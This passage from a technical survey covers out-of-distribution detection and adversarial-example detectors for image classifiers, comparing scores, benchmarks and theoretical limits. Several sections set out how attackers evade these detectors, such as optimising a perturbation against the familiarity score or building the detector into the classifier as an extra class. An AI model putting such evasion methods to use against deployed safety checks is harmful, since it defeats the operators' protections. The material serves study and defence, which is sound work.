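The figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, whereas an operator has to choose beforehand. The last row covers their own new test set of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation data. Each picture carries one of the 1,000 labels but shows something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector of this kind missed at least 64% of these pictures.

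Older classifiers do worse. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network from 2015, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that MSP misses an average of 66% of near images, with an AUROC of 0.76. On far images, a method called ASH, which prunes and rescales the activations before computing a score, misses 19%. The miss rate can vary widely between datasets even for one method on one model. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which compares images with text labels, missed 61% of the images in NINCO and 18% of those in Textures. When the familiar data were CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, it missed 60% of pictures from the similar CIFAR-10 but almost no handwritten digits.

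Papers also define "near" and "far" differently. *MM++* (2026) puts NINCO among the far sets and includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among the near sets. The latter two contain the familiar classes in corrupted or artistic form, which is covariate shift, so a high detection rate on them may be a fault.

The miss rates above all assume a false positive rate of 5%. A large service needs a far stricter threshold, which would raise them.

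### Why no score wins everywhere

In one ImageNet comparison in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of 0.95 on one test set and 0.59 on another. GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, has AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.66 on the same sets. Somebody who tested only on the first set would choose nearest-neighbour distance, but GEN is better on the second set and on average over all five sets in the comparison.

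How the classifier was trained also affects how well a detector works. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on the same images with different recipes. The unfamiliarity of the test data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the model or the detector did alone.

More accurate classifiers were not always better at detection. Average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached 76.2%, the level of the original training recipe, and then fell slightly. The decline came with recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of two images. These recipes improve accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

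SCALE, which reshapes the activations before computing the energy score, had the best average rank across the 56 models, 5.2 out of 21. It did especially well with the original training recipe, on which researchers usually develop such methods, and much less well with some others. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with those of the training data, had an average rank of 6.5 but varied less. An operator who knows nothing about a model's training might reasonably prefer GRAM.

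The ranking of scores also depends on the model's architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on small and medium image datasets. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near data, while scores based on distances to class means or decision boundaries did best on far data. On vision transformers, the best scores on far data included those that measure how much of the feature vector falls outside the directions in which training features mainly vary. Mahalanobis++ was seldom among the best on these datasets, but on ImageNet models it ranked first in 34% of cases, more often than any other score. The plain Mahalanobis score ranked first in 6%.

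### The objection that the scores answer the wrong question

According to Li and colleagues, the underlying cause of the instability is that the scores don't directly measure what the operator wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and feature scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. These properties often coincide with a change in distribution, but training a classifier only to separate known classes doesn't ensure that they will.

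The simplest example is a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classifies with 95% accuracy. When the researchers showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network only had to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and fur and four legs are probably enough for that. In another test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

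The oracle test applies the idea to four full-size ImageNet classifiers. The researchers collected the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using labels that no real detector would have. On the difficult ImageNet-OOD set, even this oracle could not separate them cleanly, and the researchers call the remaining error irreducible. That claim is somewhat too strong, because a detector with a curved boundary, such as the Mahalanobis score, could do better than a linear classifier. But the result does suggest that the features lack much of the needed information.

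A second experiment examined information that the features contain but the detector can't isolate. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions in feature space that best suited a particular unfamiliar dataset, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so the operator would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input is coming before choosing the directions.

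Logit scores flag some familiar inputs as unfamiliar and miss some unfamiliar ones. A photograph of two known objects, such as a dog beside a car, is familiar but has no single right label, so the classifier's confidence is rightly low. The AUROC for separating ImageNet pictures with several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about familiar ones, although it had no class for stripes. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold.

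### Replies to the objection

One reply is to give the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. In outlier exposure, the model learns the correct labels for familiar inputs $x$ and equal probabilities for all classes on a set of outliers $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Training this way makes the runtime score more informative, but it changes the model, so it is not purely a runtime defence.

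Li and colleagues agree that outlier exposure improves detection on most benchmarks with new classes. In their test, it did not help with handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, because training had made the model give low confidence to too many inputs.

*AOE* (2026) also gives mixed evidence. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a model trained with outlier exposure missed 31% of near inputs, while PSKD, another method in the comparison, missed 55%. On far inputs, outlier exposure missed 55% and PSKD 52%. Near inputs are normally harder to detect, so outlier exposure's higher miss rate on far inputs suggests that the model learned to detect one kind of unfamiliar input rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was less than one percentage point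 below PSKD's, a much smaller loss than Li and colleagues found on altered images.

The operator could instead add a class called "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The extra class works when its examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive. This may be true for a factory camera but is unlikely on a public road.

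Large pretrained models address this problem better, because they learn features that their final task doesn't require. Li and colleagues agree and recommend extensive pretraining over many classes. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's miss rate fell from 77% with ResNet-50 to 56% with the largest model they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2. But the oracle's error for that model was still above 5%, and the best practical score performed much worse than the oracle.

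Some of the gain may also come from pretraining data that included the test classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some modern classifiers. Li and colleagues found that such classifiers had a sharply higher AUROC with hardly any change in accuracy. EVA02-L, which had a miss rate of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, was also trained on ImageNet-21K. An operator can seldom check whether a model's pretraining data covered the "unfamiliar" test classes.

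Models that compare images with text allow another approach, which is to name what lies outside the task. NegLabel, one such method, compares an image with the known class names and with a list of other names. If $a(x, t)$ is a similarity between image $x$ and label $t$ that is always positive, the suspicious share is

$$s_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{m} a(x, \hat t_m)}{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x, \hat t_m)}$$

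where $t_c$ are the known names and $\hat t_m$ the others. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT to list 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class and used these as the other names. The best model, SigLIP2-g, then missed 51% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures, compared with 72% for its best score without such a list. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the 522 things in the pictures, it missed 6%. This counts against the view that features lack the information, at least for very large models. It also supports Li and colleagues' more basic point, since the improvement came from specifying what the detector should look for.

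Another reply is to model the familiar data directly and flag inputs with a low probability. Li and colleagues argue that detection should instead use the ratio of an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution to its probability under the familiar one, and a model of the familiar data gives only the second. In their example, familiar numbers follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a variance of 1. Flagging the numbers that a perfect model of the familiar data rates as improbable means flagging those far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Simply flagging large numbers gives 0.92, but this requires knowing that the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

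Li and colleagues show that these scores can't guarantee detection in general, but a score can still be useful for a stated purpose, as the 1.2% miss rate on plants illustrates. The most useful reply may therefore be to claim less for the scores. Few operators need to detect every possible difference from the training data. They may want to catch answers that are likely to be wrong, or a few foreseeable kinds of bad input. Li and colleagues also say that operators should choose between detecting a shift and coping with it, since a model that still works on images from a new hospital is better than one that flags them all.

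### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define mathematically when a detector can be learned. There must be a training procedure whose error, as the number of examples grows, gets as close as desired to the lowest that any detector in a chosen family could achieve. The procedure is given only labelled familiar examples, and it must meet this standard for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

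Learning to detect inputs unlike the training data is impossible if the distributions can be anything. Suppose some pictures could come from either the training source or an unfamiliar one. Whether the detector should flag them depends on how often the unfamiliar source produces them, and the training data contains no information about that. The same training data can therefore be consistent with opposite correct decisions, and collecting more of it won't help.

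Fang and colleagues also prove that, even when the distributions do not overlap, learning is impossible if the detector family has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension, the standard measure) and its members can accept an unlimited number of different inputs as familiar. Their positive results need further restrictions. For example, learning can succeed if the set of possible inputs is finite and the family is rich enough, or if only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible and the family meets a compatibility condition.

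The theorem rules out a guarantee for all cases, but it doesn't show that detectors fail on any particular dataset. Anyone who claims that a detector works therefore needs to specify which unfamiliar inputs it covers.

### When the benchmark is contaminated

Even a well-defined claim can fail when tested. Balachandran, an independent researcher, audited a detector that switches off parts of a language model and measures how its response changes. On a benchmark of scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, meaning it usually ranked memos as more familiar than the familiar documents.

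That was correct, because the model had trained on memos. Whoever built the split had labelled memos as unfamiliar without removing them from the training data or from the examples used to fit the detector. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the model and got 0.911. The Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937 and nearest-neighbour distance from 0.634 to 0.924. Because these two had stayed above 0.5 on the faulty split, a tester might have taken them for weak detectors and stopped investigating.

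The paper proposes a check that needs no retraining. A leak is likely if a linear classifier given the true labels separates the groups almost perfectly while every detector fitted only on familiar data stays below 0.65. In a controlled test, the check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm on 32 clean cases. It then flagged one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran judges to be hard rather than leaked. Standard pairs usually combine two separate collections, so they are less prone to this mistake than a split an operator makes from one dataset.

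Published benchmarks have other faults. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), who created NINCO, found that more than half the images in some popular "unfamiliar" sets showed objects from ImageNet's classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. The familiar images contain errors too. The 655 mislabelled pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. The uncorrected set cannot be used to verify a false positive rate of 0.05%, because these pictures alone could produce 26 times as many alarms as that rate allows.

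### When an attacker alters an unfamiliar input

So far the horse has been an honest mistake. An attacker who wants the service to accept it can search for a small change $\delta$ that makes it look familiar:

$$\min_{\delta}\; s(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

All the scores above come from the network's own logits or features, so a white-box attacker can run this search as they would for an ordinary adversarial example. The search is perhaps even easier, since any known label will do.

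Sehwag and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Open-World Machine Learning*, found that slightly altered unfamiliar images easily evaded the detectors of the time. Adversarial training against altered versions of familiar images still left classifiers vulnerable to altered versions of unfamiliar ones.

Newer detectors still have this weakness. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested post-hoc scores under several standard attacks. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SCALE had an AUROC of 0.66 under an attack that takes one large step. Under an attack that takes many small steps, some detectors fell below 0.06, which means they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. None of these attacks was designed for a particular detector, so an adaptive attack could do more damage. An operator who expects deliberate attacks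 should not rely on a familiarity score for protection, and should test any detector of small malicious changes separately.

### Choosing a score and the data to test it on

The best score depends on what the service needs to detect. Few scores do better than MSP at catching likely mistakes on familiar kinds of input. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar images with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.50 for GRAM. But MSP was worse than GRAM at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.90. A service that needs to detect both likely mistakes and unfamiliar inputs should probably use two scores with separate thresholds.

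To detect inputs from new classes, the operator can start with the energy score or SCALE if the model is a conventionally trained convolutional network. For heavily regularised models, Krumpl and colleagues recommend distances or feature statistics, such as nearest-neighbour distance, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis++ is a sensible addition for large ImageNet models. These are only candidates to compare on the exact model that will be deployed, and again after any retraining.

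Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to shorten the search for a good detection score by predicting which scores would work well from how tightly a model's training features cluster around their class means. Their shortlists held about eight of 22 scores. When they moved the method from one small convolutional network to another, the performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 36% to 65% smaller than with random shortlists of the same size. On 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as theirs. Even with a good shortlist, the operator needs test data to find the best score on it.

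For the photograph service, that data would fall into five groups:

| Held-out data | Examples | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Recent customer photographs of cars, trucks and dogs | No alarm |
| Known classes in new forms | Trucks in snow, drawings of dogs | No alarm if the label is right |
| Near classes | Buses, vans, wolves, horses | Alarm |
| Far inputs | Receipts, screenshots, blank frames | Alarm |
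| Altered unfamiliar inputs | Horses changed to look familiar to the detector | Alarm, if attacks are part of the threat model |

The operator should report results for each group separately, at the threshold the service will use. An average across groups could hide a failure on buses if the detector does well on receipts, which are easier. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that about 650 pictures are enough to measure a group's miss rate to within four percentage points, provided the pictures are independent and not dozens of shots of one bus.

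The operator has to hold back some unfamiliar classes until the final test. Many scores have settings, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the standard benchmark software, can tune them automatically on a sample of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the operator uses buses to choose the settings, the result on buses is weak evidence of how the detector will handle vans. OpenOOD leaves outlier training out of its ImageNet-1k tests because outliers that don't overlap with the test data are hard to find. An operator who trains with outliers faces the same difficulty, and should divide the data by class rather than by picture. To use a known class as the unfamiliar one, the operator has to remove it from the training data of both the classifier and the detector, or repeat the mistake with the memos.

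Checking inputs one at a time is also inadequate for a system that acts over time. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, where each action changes the next observation. Several detectors did well on altered observations and sudden changes of conditions. Delayed observations were much harder to detect, because each one can look normal but arrive too late. Testing a detector for such a system requires whole runs in which a fault begins partway through, and the results should include how long detection takes.

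## Detecting adversarial examples from a single input

An adversarial example, such as a picture of a truck altered so that the photograph service labels it a car, may look ordinary to people and to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have therefore built detectors that look for traces of the alteration without needing the original picture. The four main approaches are to train a second network on examples of attacks, measure where the input's features lie, compare the model's answer for the input with its answer for a simplified copy, and check how well a network trained on normal pictures can reproduce the input.

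### A trained detector network

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an image classifier. They first trained the classifier as usual on CIFAR-10, then used a known attack to make an altered version of every training picture. Next, they froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector to tell the originals from the altered versions. The detector uses the activations of one of the classifier's intermediate layers to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial.

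The detector was tested on equal numbers of original and altered pictures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Its accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's own accuracy below 30%, even though people couldn't see the changes. But the detector worked best on attacks like those in its training data. Detectors trained on large changes usually did poorly on smaller changes from the same attack. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on a simple one-step attack also did poorly on a stronger attack that takes several small steps.

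Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who has full access to the detector. Let $J_{\text{cls}}$ be the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$, and $J_{\text{det}}$ the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Within the limit on pixel changes, the attacker looks for an altered picture $x'$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}(x', \text{adversarial})$$

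The weight $\sigma$ sets how much of the search goes into fooling the detector. When $\sigma$ was 0.3 or 0.4 and no pixel value changed by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, the detector did little better than guessing and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

The researchers then trained a new detector on attacks of this kind, generating new ones throughout training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every value of $\sigma$. That is a real improvement, but 70% accuracy on a balanced test means only that the true positive rate is 40 percentage points above the false positive rate, as it would be for a detector that flags 60% of attacks and 20% of legitimate pictures.

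### Statistics of the features

Feature-based detectors start from the idea that an altered truck may get the label "car" without having features typical of cars. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a density estimate that Feinman and colleagues proposed. The operator stores the features of the training pictures. When the classifier gives a new input the label $t$, the detector compares the input's features $h(x)$ with those of the training pictures $X_t$ that carry that label:

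$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{w^2}\right)$$

A training picture at distance $w$ from the input contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $2w$ contributes only 0.018. A low average means that few pictures with that label lie nearby, so the detector raises an alarm.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points fill a flat surface evenly, doubling the radius around an input takes in four times as many of them. If they fill a volume, it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate thus gives a local dimension, which a detector can estimate from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

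$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The hope is that an attack moves the input off the surface where normal data lie, into surroundings with a higher dimension.

### Comparison with a simplified copy

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) relies on the fact that pictures contain more detail than a classifier needs. Its detector runs the classifier on both the input and a "squeezed" copy, made by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing each pixel towards its neighbours. If the attack depends on fine details, squeezing may remove them, and the prediction then changes sharply.

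The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, or their L1 distance, $\lVert p(x) - p(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$. Suppose a two-class model gives (0.90, 0.10) for the input. If it gives (0.88, 0.12) for the squeezed copy, the score is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. If it gives (0.30, 0.70), the score is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.2. The score reaches its maximum of 2 when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and of another after it.

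Different squeezers undo different attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, reducing a picture to pure black and white turns a pixel of 0.1 into 0, even if an attacker has raised it to 0.4. This doesn't help if the attacker has changed a few pixels from one extreme to the other, but smoothing often does. Xu and colleagues therefore used several squeezers and took the highest score. They set each threshold on legitimate pictures, aiming for 5% false positives, and tested eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

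| Pictures | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Squeezing hardly affects the digits, which are almost black and white already, so even a score of 0.04 would raise an alarm. On CIFAR-10, 0.04 would pass and 1.2 would raise an alarm, while on ImageNet 1.2 would narrowly pass.

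Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from some of the most advanced attacks but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes changes too large for squeezing to remove. Setting the threshold to give fewer false positives also makes the detector miss more attacks. At a false positive rate of 1.3% on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 62% of successful attacks.

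Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows about the detector by penalising a high squeezing score during the search, and tested this attack only on digits. With no limit on the changes, it succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do, though many of the resulting pictures looked strange. Picking the black-and-white cutoff at random cut the success rate to 17%, but preparing the attack for three cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%.

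When the researchers limited the change in each pixel to 0.3, the success rate was 1%. But they apparently got this figure by trimming the changes from the unlimited attack, and an attack that searches within the limit from the start could do better. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks easily bypass the combined detector with minimal visible distortion.

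### Reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains autoencoders only on normal pictures, so they should rebuild normal pictures well and do worse on anything unlike them. Its first detector therefore flags a picture $x$ when the reconstruction error $\lVert x - ae(x) \rVert_p$ is high, where $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt picture.

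A small attack may leave the reconstruction error low, so the second detector runs the classifier on both the input and the reconstruction and measures how much the probabilities differ, much as feature squeezing does. If neither detector flags the input, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original. This reconstruction step, which Meng and Chen call the reformer, is meant to undo changes too small for the detectors to catch.

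The researchers first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. On digits, MagNet flagged or correctly labelled at least 99% of the altered pictures from each of nine attacks, and 92% from a tenth. On CIFAR-10, the figure ranged from 76% to 100%, depending on the attack. MagNet also lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures from 90.6% to 86.8%. The researchers call this reduction small, but it means about four more errors per hundred normal pictures.

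MagNet can also fail against an attacker who does not know about it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that it is less effective against attacks that keep the L1 distance (the sum of the sizes of all pixel changes) small. Meng and Chen had tested MagNet only against attacks that limit the other three common distances.

When the attacker included the reformer in the search, every altered picture fooled it. Meng and Chen responded by training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random at runtime. They tested this reformer without the detectors. Pictures prepared for one autoencoder almost always fooled that one, but the classifier got more than 90% of them right with any of the others. With random selection, accuracy was about 81%.

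That result is close to what one would expect, since the defender picks the autoencoder the attacker targeted one time in eight. Meng and Chen did not test an attacker who searches for a picture that fools all eight. An attacker might also succeed by resubmitting the same picture. If the service picks again for every request, a picture that fools one of the eight autoencoders has about a 49% chance of getting through within five tries.

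### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Metzen and colleagues' network and the density estimate. They used MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. Their classifiers were 99.4% accurate on MNIST and 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. In every attack, the attacker tried to make the classifier output a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

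Detectors can be tested against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a similar detector, finds a picture that defeats it, and tries that picture on the real system.

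The basic attack looks for a picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the altered picture close to the original $x$. The second term, $\ell$, falls as the logit of the chosen wrong label rises above the others, and the constant $c$ balances the two.

To defeat a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner built it into the classifier. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F$, and the detector has an output $Z_D$ that is positive when it raises an alarm. They added one more class, "adversarial", with the logit

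$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

If the photograph service's logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6, so "adversarial" wins. If the detector's output is −0.5, the extra class gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the ordinary label wins. The attacker can now run the usual attack on this combined classifier with, say, "car" as the target. Any picture that succeeds also evades the detector, because "adversarial" is just another class the attack has to avoid, and attacks on classifiers are already good at avoiding other classes.

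The table gives the results for the first two attackers. "Change" is the average L2 distance between the original and the altered picture. Without a detector, it was 2.05 on MNIST and about 0.17 on the CIFAR-10 classifier that Metzen and colleagues' detector protects.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Flags 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; change rises to 2.26 |
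| Separate network that reads the picture | Flags 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; change rises to 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network | Flags 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Evades it; change rises to 0.23 |
| Principal components of the picture | Works on MNIST, finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evades it by changing only the leading components |
| Classifier restricted to leading components | Not reported | Easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network |
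| Principal components of inner layers | First stage flags 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a whole set of pictures | Misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Density estimate on features | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on MNIST; change rises to 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | Flags 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; change rises to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
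| Blurring the picture | Undoes 80% of attacks that only just succeed | Succeeds with no increase in change |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against the unaware attacker, mostly because the original tests used weaker attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for instance, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. The first two detectors in the table also did badly on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of normal pictures.

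Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. An attacker who didn't know them still defeated the extra-class detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed when there was no detector. For Metzen and colleagues' design, 84% of pictures prepared using a copy of the detector also fooled the real one, rising to 98% when the changes were 28% larger.

The randomised method, which uses dropout, was the most resistant. The defender runs the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and raises an alarm if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the extra-class formula above, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They found that the detector's score made the search work badly, so they changed the attack to look for pictures that fool many randomised networks at once. That version succeeded 98%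 of the time.

Even so, they regard dropout as the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, because it forced the attacker to make much larger changes. People could begin to notice these changes on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they were still invisible, even at five times the original size.

Carlini and Wagner tested only small images. They also had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the original code wasn't available, so some of the originals may have worked slightly better. But this could hardly explain the full-knowledge results, which were similar across very different designs.

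### Traits that were not intrinsic

Each detector relies on the assumption that adversarial examples share a trait that normal images lack. Carlini and Wagner found no such trait, and in several cases they could explain why one had seemed to exist.

The clearest case involves principal components, the directions in which a collection of pictures varies, ordered from most variation to least. Hendrycks and Gimpel had observed that adversarial digits have unusually large values on the last components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the blank border around each MNIST digit. The border pixels are almost always zero, and the last components consist mostly of those pixels, which typical attacks change slightly. An attacker can avoid the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, adversarial and normal images did not differ on the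 last components.

Whether adversarial examples have low density in feature space also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the altered picture had a higher density than its original 80% of the time, so by this measure the attack usually made the picture look more normal. Adversarial examples are often sensitive to blurring or to random changes in the network because ordinary attacks aren't designed to avoid this. If the attacker includes the blur or the randomness in the search, the sensitivity mostly disappears, though avoiding sensitivity to the randomness takes larger changes to the picture.

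The same probably holds for the patterns that trained detector networks learn. These are real regularities in the output of particular attacks, so the networks work very well on the attacks in their training data, but a new attack need not produce the same patterns.

### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detecting a manipulated input and labelling it correctly is smaller than it seems. A detector here is a complete system that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust for a picture $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. From any detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects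 an input and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

Suppose the attacker changes a picture $x$ of a truck into a picture $\hat{x}$ that is at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses the detector's label, which must be right because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one, $x'$, that the detector accepts, and uses the label of $x'$.

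The search always finds something, because the original truck is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may stop at a different picture, but the triangle inequality limits how far that picture can be from the truck:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

If the detector accepts a picture within $\varepsilon$ of the truck, it labels that picture correctly, so the label of $x'$ must be "truck". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

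This classifier is impossible to run in practice, because it would have to search more than $10^{2900}$ pictures for a 32 by 32 colour picture whose values may each move by up to 4 steps out of 255. It is still useful for checking researchers' claims about detectors. The construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any in existence, then either its inventors have made a major discovery that they did not report or the results are wrong.

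The check subtracts a detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which gives a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for L2 changes of up to 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half that distance. The feature-squeezing results on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 1 imply at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier at 0.5. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers better than the state of the art.

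Most of those 12 had been tested only against fixed attacks, so their high detection rates were little evidence of how they would perform in the worst case. Some inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak. The 2021 detector also had good reported results on digits under a distance limit so large that an attacker could replace an average digit with a different one, so the attack used in that test must have been poor.

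The theorem doesn't prove any of the claims false, because a slow classifier that good might exist. Detection also keeps an advantage, since a robust detector can cover changes twice as large as an equally robust classifier can. Methods with mathematical guarantees show about this ratio. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison guaranteed the right label for 39% of pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A certified detector guaranteed either the right label or a rejection for 37% of pictures with changes of up to 8/255. That guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within the limit, but it doesn't cover the other 63% of pictures.

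The best robust classifiers have changed since Tramèr made his comparison, so anyone who checks a new detector this way should use current figures. The check also requires error rates at a particular threshold, not just an AUROC.

### Attackers who don't adapt

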